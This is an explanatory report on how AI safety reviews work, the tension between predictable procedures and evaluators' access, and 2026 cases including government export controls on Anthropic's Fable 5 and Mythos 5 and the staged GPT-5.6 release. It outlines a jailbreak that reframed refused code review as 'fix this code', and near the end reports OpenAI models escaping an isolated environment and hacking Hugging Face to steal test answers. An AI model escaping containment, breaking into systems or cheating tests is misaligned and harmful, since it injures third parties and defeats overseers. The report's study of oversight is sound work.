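# Predictable procedures and the power to demand information in AI safety reviews

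## How AI safety reviews work and what the two complaints are about

In an AI safety review, a body outside the company that built an AI model examines the model or the safeguards around it. The outside body is called the evaluator, and the company is called the developer, or "provider" in EU law. The review can happen before or after the model goes on sale, and its result may affect whether and how the developer offers the model. Most reviews concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Evaluators mainly check whether a model could help someone with biological or chemical weapons or with hacking, and whether it behaves in ways that could put it beyond its operators' control.

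Governments became involved in AI safety reviews in late 2023. The UK government set up what it called the first state-backed body of this kind because, according to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), developers mostly tested their own models, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results.

There are two main complaints about AI safety reviews. Developers say they cannot tell which of their models a government will review, by what standard or for how long. Evaluators say they see only what developers choose to show them. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

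### Who does the reviewing

In Britain the reviewer is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models under voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

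Its American counterpart is a small centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The centre was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now called CAISSI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). US security agencies also take part. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models".

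The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Private evaluators work alongside these bodies. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

### A review in five steps

The first step in a review is deciding which models it covers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the AI Security Institute said it picked models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. In the EU, the process starts with the developer, which must notify the European Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced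 models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead examined how four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) used their most capable models internally, whether or not a release was coming. Decisions about coverage also need revisiting, because a web-search tool or extra training can give an old model abilities that nobody tested. The AI Security Institute counted such changes among the occasions for testing again.

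The developer then gives the evaluators access to the model and, if it is willing or obliged, supplies documents and makes staff available. The AI Security Institute wanted regular technical discussions with the people who knew the model best, and the developer's own test results to calibrate against. Evaluators also need protection, such as a promise that the developer will not log their test questions.

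After the handover, evaluators have limited time to test the model. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that most of the relevant developers have signed, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In July 2026, some testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

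Testing itself uses several methods, and the cheap ones are the weakest. Evaluators can run automated question sets, or put the model in charge of a computer and set it a task, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. They can have specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help out of it. Most expensively, they can run an uplift study, which compares people working with the model to people working with existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute arranged these in tiers, so that a worrying result in one triggered the next:

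| Tier | What it adds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Manual work, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

A week of access is therefore enough time for little more than the light tier, and the institute warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

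A model's score also depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Two competent teams can therefore get different scores from the same model. The institute said it was far from claiming that its methods could draw out as much of a model's ability as a determined attacker could.

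A test score becomes a finding only once someone has decided how much ability is too much. That decision requires an account of how the ability would lead to harm, who would use it and what obstacles they would face. Much of the available vocabulary comes from developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, places a model in its "High" biological and chemical category if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. That is a real standard, but deciding what counts as "meaningful" takes a good deal of judgement. The AI Security Institute aimed to settle in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. It had not done so when it described this aim, and it thought the science was too young for an evaluation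 to certify any system as safe.

The last step is for someone to act on the finding, though this doesn't always happen. AISI's founding paper gave it no responsibility for release decisions, so it usually has influence when a developer fixes a weakness before launch. Nobody in the US government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The AI Office can require changes to a model and impose fines. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, a non-binding agreement with AI companies, the results of outside audits go to a committee of the company's own board, according to HotHardware's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.

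### What each kind of access can show

"Access" can mean many things, and even a diligent evaluator with the wrong kind can answer the wrong question. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to test it. They grade access to the model from black-box (prompts in, answers out) through grey-box (some view of the internals) to white-box (full view). The table follows their scheme but splits the black-box level because the differences within it matter so much.

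| What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The finished model, safeguards on | Can a user get dangerous help from the product as it stands? |
| A version without trained refusals, or with the filters off | What could the model do for someone who broke the safeguards? |
| The model's written reasoning before each answer | Did it fail at the task, or refuse, or hold back? |
| Some internals, and the ability to train the model further | How far does its ability go with effort, and how likely is a rare answer? |
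| Full internals | Does it have abilities or habits that prompting never brings out? |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Are the developer's claims true, and what did it leave out? |

The difference between the top two rows causes the most trouble in practice. If a finished model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the evaluator learns that the safeguard works against that prompt, but not whether the model could answer correctly without it. The AI Security Institute therefore asked for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, as well as the version meant for the public. NIST reported that American developers frequently gave CAISI similar models, with safeguards reduced or removed.

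Grey-box access helps evaluators detect rare events. Suppose a model produces a particular dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. The chance that an evaluator sees it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 39 per cent for 500 attempts. The evaluator will therefore probably miss an answer that is likely to appear once thousands of people use the model. A model chooses its words by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. An evaluator with grey-box access can read those probabilities and calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

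White-box access goes further, letting the evaluator read and alter the model's internal activity while it runs, and retrain it with goals of the evaluator's choosing. Evaluators don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They can use many of these tools through a connection that leaves the weights on the developer's servers, or they can work on site. The risk of leaks still rises with the depth of access, so a developer who is reluctant to grant it isn't always evading scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues warn that some grey-box data can let an outsider work out details of a model's design.

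Reviewers need records to answer some questions that they can't answer by testing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a system, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. Prompting a model can't establish how much computing power went into training it, or whether the safety team's worst result made it into the published summary. Somebody has to read the files and talk to staff to find out. A signed statement from the company is an easier substitute. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful, but METR still has to rely on OpenAI's word.

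### Taking the complaints apart

Predictability is how well a developer can tell in advance whether a reviewer will examine its model, what standard will apply, how long the review will last and what consequences could follow. It has four parts, and a review process can have some without the others. Scope is which models a review covers. The standard is the set of criteria a model must meet. Timing is when the review starts and when it must end. Reasons are the reviewer's explanation of a result, which lets a developer fix the fault and better predict the outcome of the next review.

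A reviewer can supply some of these and withhold others. For instance, Executive Order 14409 caps the government's early access at 30 days but leaves the threshold for a covered model to a classified process. A developer that takes part therefore knows more about the timing than about which models are covered.

Criteria are the standards a model must meet, and test items are the particular questions or attacks an evaluator uses to check whether it meets them. Criteria can be published without the test items, just as a driving examiner can publish the standard for a safe left turn without publishing the route. Much of the argument over secrecy in AI reviews is muddled because people use "the test" to mean either one.

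Reviews can also be consistent, meaning that similar cases get similar results regardless of the developer, evaluator or date. A reviewer that applied the same secret rule to everyone would be consistent but hard to predict. Two agencies that published different rules would each be predictable, but similar cases could get different results depending on which agency reviewed them.

Evaluators, for their part, lack authority over information. Any evaluator can ask a developer for information, but compelling the developer to provide it requires a law. A power to compel here means legal authority to demand documents, answers or access to a model, backed by a penalty for refusal or falsehood. The AI Office has such a power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is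 higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer for refusing to answer, even if the developer has done nothing else wrong, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A developer that is compelled to answer may still give an untrue answer. Verifying the answer takes skilled people, time and enough access to check it against other evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. So for now a reviewer has to take some statements on trust, and a penalty for lying gives the developer a reason to tell the truth.

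A reviewer can have deep access to a developer's models and records without the power to compel it. In its 2026 pilot, METR saw internal models and non-public records by agreement, which is more than many legal demands would produce. But the agreement also let any company drop out silently partway through.

### One model, two reviews

Suppose a company builds a model called Tern, and Tern is good at finding flaws in software.

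In one country, the reviewer can demand any information it wants about a company's model, Tern. It gets the weights, the internal test reports and interviews with the people who wrote them within days, because refusal carries a heavy fine. With its safeguards off, Tern solves 14 of 20 hacking exercises. No law or guideline sets a score or any other threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release. After seven weeks the reviewer orders the company to hold Tern back and gives no reason, though a rival's model that solved 15 of the exercises went on sale in the spring. Although the reviewer knows nearly everything worth knowing about Tern, the company cannot tell whether to retrain it, add safeguards or wait.

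Across the border, the reviewer has published a criterion that a model with its safeguards on must not enable a person with no hacking experience to break into a well-maintained company network. It promises a decision within 20 business days, with written reasons, but it has no right to data. The company offers it five days of access to the finished product, over a connection with a daily cap that several testers share. Every attack fails, and the reviewer reports that it found no breach. Two months earlier, the company's own testers had got past the safeguards in an afternoon, but the company has not shared their report.

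The company has no complaint in the second country, because it knew the standard and the date and was given reasons. The evaluator had a clear question but no way to answer it, and a longer rulebook would not give it access to the testers' report. Similarly, more legal powers in the first country would not help the company understand what 14 out of 20 means.

People who take both complaints seriously disagree about the remedy. Some would keep review voluntary and its criteria confidential, because they think developers are more open with a reviewer who cannot punish them and that publishing a threshold helps those who want to stay just below it. Others want a law that would give reviewers the power to demand information and, in return, require them to follow stated criteria, meet deadlines and give reasons for their decisions.

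Some people in both camps take a third position, that the rules should be clearer. Among evaluators, METR asked after its pilot for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to an assessor and to the public, and the AI Security Institute wanted a shared framework for thresholds. The two camps disagree about who should be able to read the rules and whether anyone could enforce them.

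## Why developers say reviews are unpredictable

Most of the developers' case rests on two episodes in the summer of 2026. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launch. Two weeks later it got OpenAI to keep a new model from nearly all its customers. Both companies were launching models while officials were still writing the rules. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release, and agencies had until August to work out how to assess them.

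### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to defend important systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with more safeguards. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them.

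According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, the AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The worst possible finding was a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of hacking tasks instead of just one. Nobody found one, but Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

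Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the launch several times and they did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites another person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. Both claims come from Anthropic's side. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say officials had warned Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order.

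The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the issue on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials. A White House official said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that the government checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

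Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who described the controls as a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

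At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign users in America, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

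It is unclear how much Lutnick explained. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw his letter. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could obtain the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He probably named a general danger without giving the evidence for it. Anthropic wrote that night that the government had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. Officials may also have had a concern they did not share. Semafor reported that they suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

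The fullest outside description of the jailbreak is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to its author, the security expert Katie Moussouris. Amazon's researchers used some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, while Sacks thought that a way to operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

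Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing out of Fable that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, with its best product at stake. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and the same trick might have got more out of Fable on harder code. Anthropic says the trick exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government's own evidence isn't public.

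Talks in Washington went on for more than two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

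As conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. He did not say whether the classifier, the promises or something else had led to the return.

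### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience was calmer. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, including in White House meetings with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer.

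The White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small group of approved partners. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had also spoken to Altman that week and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

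On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, complying with the request but objecting to it in the same announcement. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It wanted a repeatable process for future releases. OpenAI also reported that Sol, the most powerful version, stayed below the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI set that threshold and ran those tests, so the results don't show that the model was safe, but they do show that a developer could meet its own published standard and still not know what the government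 would do.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). But a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", so the review may well have done some good.

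The White House official had a point about the law, since the executive order bars mandatory licensing of new models and OpenAI did agree to the limits. But a week earlier, according to Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Later in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). A developer listening to all three officials would struggle to tell whether it needed permission. It would also struggle to rely on any permission it got. Anthropic believed on 9 June that the government had agreed, or at least did not object, but that did not protect it on 12 June.

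### Did the process fail them?

The developers' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Developers need notice of what a reviewer will require, so that they can plan a release and comply.
- In these episodes the government gave them no standard, no timetable and no proper reasons.
- Therefore the process failed them.

The premise about notice is fairly easy to defend. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on Fable's cyber safeguards. Once it knew which behaviour the government objected to, it built a classifier in under three weeks to block that behaviour. Nobody could have warned it about Amazon's particular trick, but officials could have told it how bad a jailbreak had to be before they would act. Anthropic could then have decided whether to widen the safeguards or delay the launch. Notice also matters for obeying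 an order, because a company that can't check nationality can only obey an immediate ban on foreign users by shutting its product down.

But Anthropic had more warning than its complaint suggests. It had withheld the first Mythos model from the public in April because of the danger, and it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable. If Fox Business's sources are right, it also knew that officials would be watching this launch closely. It could have prepared a plan for pausing the product at short notice and tried to agree with the government on what would trigger a pause.

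The premise about standards, timetables and reasons is mostly right but a bit too sweeping. Here is what the two companies got on each of the four parts of predictability:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No stated rule before launch; the day after the 12 June order, an official named "Mythos level" as the bar | The same bar, which OpenAI could have guessed from Anthropic's case |
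| Standard | Fix the jailbreak, with no stated level of success | None made public |
| Timing | 90 minutes to withdraw, by Anthropic's account; no public date for return | No fixed date; Altman hoped for a couple of weeks |
| Reasons | A general fear of foreign military use, plus verbal evidence of a jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |

The government did give a rough rule for which models were covered. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, as GPT-5.6 then did. But the official did not say how to measure that level. Anthropic also could hardly have foreseen the use of export controls. Its customers use the models over the internet while the models stay on the company's servers, and export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover this kind of remote access.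 One expert said the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

The developers' strongest argument is the lack of a standard. A developer can understand "fix it or withdraw it" and still not know how good the fix has to be. Press accounts at the time suggested that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe is impossible. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argued that rules that assume perfect control might leave no room for useful frontier models. The government then accepted a classifier that blocks one technique almost every time, so it didn't require perfection in the end, but nobody has said what standard it used. Anthropic and its partners have since started drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks to fill the gap.

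Members of Congress couldn't find the standard either. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the controls, when it might do so, and who would decide. A developer with a similar model would want to know the same things. The letter doesn't prove that Anthropic knew as little, since officials may have told it more in private.

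The complaint about reasons is weaker, because Anthropic had Amazon's findings and so knew the technical problem or could make a good guess. But it had no explanation of why officials thought this jailbreak was so much worse than the ones that affect every other model. Outsiders knew even less, because the Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters don't necessarily go through the same consultation between departments as a licence, and that this one had not. He also denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks for itself.

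The secrecy also led some people to suspect that the export controls were a punishment. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the controls were a punishment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed out that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, how to fix it and how likely other models were to face the same treatment. The department could have done most of this without revealing the jailbreak.

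Officials can reasonably reply that a new danger may cause harm before a procedure can be completed. Fable was already on sale to the public. If Amazon's trick had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, anyone with an account could have used abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release. On 12 June, the officials did not yet have the results of Anthropic's later tests, and the developer would not agree to a pause when they spoke by phone. It can make sense to act before all the facts are known when the possible harm is very large and the decision can be undone later.

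That reply is convincing for the short notice on 12 June, but less so for the next 18 days, when Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily and the government still published no test for lifting the controls. It is also less convincing if the worry was not new. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that report is right, someone could have objected before 9 June, when a delay would have disrupted far fewer people.

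The reply hardly applies to GPT-5.6, which wasn't on the market and had been with officials for a month. In that case, officials could say that the executive order was only three weeks old and the agencies hadn't finished the framework. That excuse is reasonable, but it gets weaker with time. Since the threshold will be classified, developers may not be able to read the rule even after it exists.

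The process failed the developers in one important way, since neither could find out in advance what would satisfy the government. Even so, the government might have been right to pause Fable and to stagger GPT-5.6's release.

### Who bears the cost

Anthropic lost its newest models for more than two weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its rivals' products were still available. OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales. Both companies were large enough to absorb the losses and could fly senior engineers to Washington within days. A small developer with one good model and nobody in Washington would probably have a much harder time, though neither episode involved one.

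Customers lost access to Fable even though they had no part in the dispute. Companies that had built it into their own software had to find every place it was running, work out whether foreign employees could reach it, and check their contracts and internal rules before switching to another model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It helped that Anthropic's other models remained available. Small businesses probably waited longest for GPT-5.6, since few of them were likely to be among the roughly 20 approved partners.

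Cyber defenders have perhaps the strongest grievance. Amazon's jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that other models could find flaws too and that attackers would soon have tools almost as good. The signatories had an interest in keeping tools they use, but they also have expertise in the work. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back from 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on 30 June. The new classifier is a continuing drawback because it sends some routine coding and debugging to a weaker model.

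The developers' complaint leaves out the people a cyberattack could have harmed if the government had waited and been wrong. Those people don't get meetings at the Commerce Department, as developers do. Nobody outside government can say how likely such an attack was, because officials have published neither their evaluation of the jailbreak nor their evidence about China.

The order may also hurt the reviewers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. So far Anthropic has instead promised officials earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. But it made those promises while negotiating the return of its best models, and Lutnick can reimpose the licence if the company breaks its commitments, so it's hard to know how much it would have offered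 freely.

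## Why evaluators say they cannot get complete data

The British and American testing institutes depend on voluntary agreements and have no regulatory powers or legal right to demand more than developers offer. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to show CAISI, the American institute, their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five big American labs then had agreements with CAISI, but it still had no permanent legal standing. If a company refuses to hand over a document, sends an early version of a model or stops taking part, neither institute can do much except ask again.

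Evaluators argue that the findings people most want from a reviewer are usually negative: the model can't do something dangerous, nobody got past the safeguards, the model doesn't seem to be hiding what it can do. In their view, a negative finding is only as good as the search behind it. If the developer chooses which version the reviewer tests, which records it reads and when it has to stop, the developer influences the finding, even if nobody at the company means to hide anything. The reviewer often can't tell how much is missing, either.

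### CAISI's year

CAISI had completed its 40-odd assessments by May on little money. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports CAISI's budget as only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, probably because it leaves out the loan.

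In April the White House forced out the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that the testing continued. Developers don't always want a weak evaluator. OpenAI, for example, sided with CAISI in this dispute and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

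CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that in October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to its own decision-making, under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories cite anonymous sources, but they describe much the same change.

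Some people think the move could help, since officials closer to the president might get more attention and money. They might also get better data, because a developer that remembers what happened to Fable would probably hesitate to refuse a White House request. Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury findings the industry dislikes. Without published reports, outsiders can't check whether that is happening, or what the centre asked developers for and didn't get.

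Good data also does little if nobody uses it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department took it offline in June, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

### America first, then Britain

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

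AISI had already failed to get access to one important model by then. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It isn't certain that the White House request was why Anthropic did not provide the model. Anthropic said the reason was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

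On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, repeated the report without confirmation from the White House or either company.

AISI's access depends on the developer's government as well as the developer. A British law might not have helped much in this case, since one that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not cover a model reserved for American organisations.

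### What private evaluators sign up to

Private evaluators have no more legal power than the institutes, and they usually have to accept conditions on what they publish. METR, for example, described the terms of its June 2026 work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR (2026) said both sides understood this approval as a check for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

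METR also depends on developers' cooperation for most of its work. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports, 12 of which involved the developer as a partner. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. A company that disliked METR's findings could choose not to invite it back. Nobody has shown that this possibility has changed a METR report, and METR has published many findings that its partners must have disliked. Still, the Associated Press says that the big AI companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them.

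### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented example of restricted access comes from an accident investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models in an environment meant to be isolated. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

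OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another private safety group, to investigate the models' behavior. METR had just published a list of what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. Four weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported what the three investigators had found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The table compares METR's list with what they got.

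| What METR wanted | What the investigators got | What they couldn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| To run every model involved in similar situations | No access to the main model | Whether that model would do it again, or do something worse |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, within a one-week scope | Whether that week was typical |
| To search the training data for causes | Earlier episodes during training were out of scope | Why the models behaved this way |
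| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days at first, then two return visits | How much they missed by relying on AI to read most of the material |

OpenAI set the one-week limit, from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, from noze, gives the figures for the transcripts and messages and reports that the training episodes were excluded.

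The main model is the most serious omission. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a review that covers only models intended for release would never have examined it. OpenAI said it had shut the model down, encrypted it and restricted access, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Those precautions were sensible after the model had hacked another company, but because of them the investigators could only read what the model had done, not run experiments on it.

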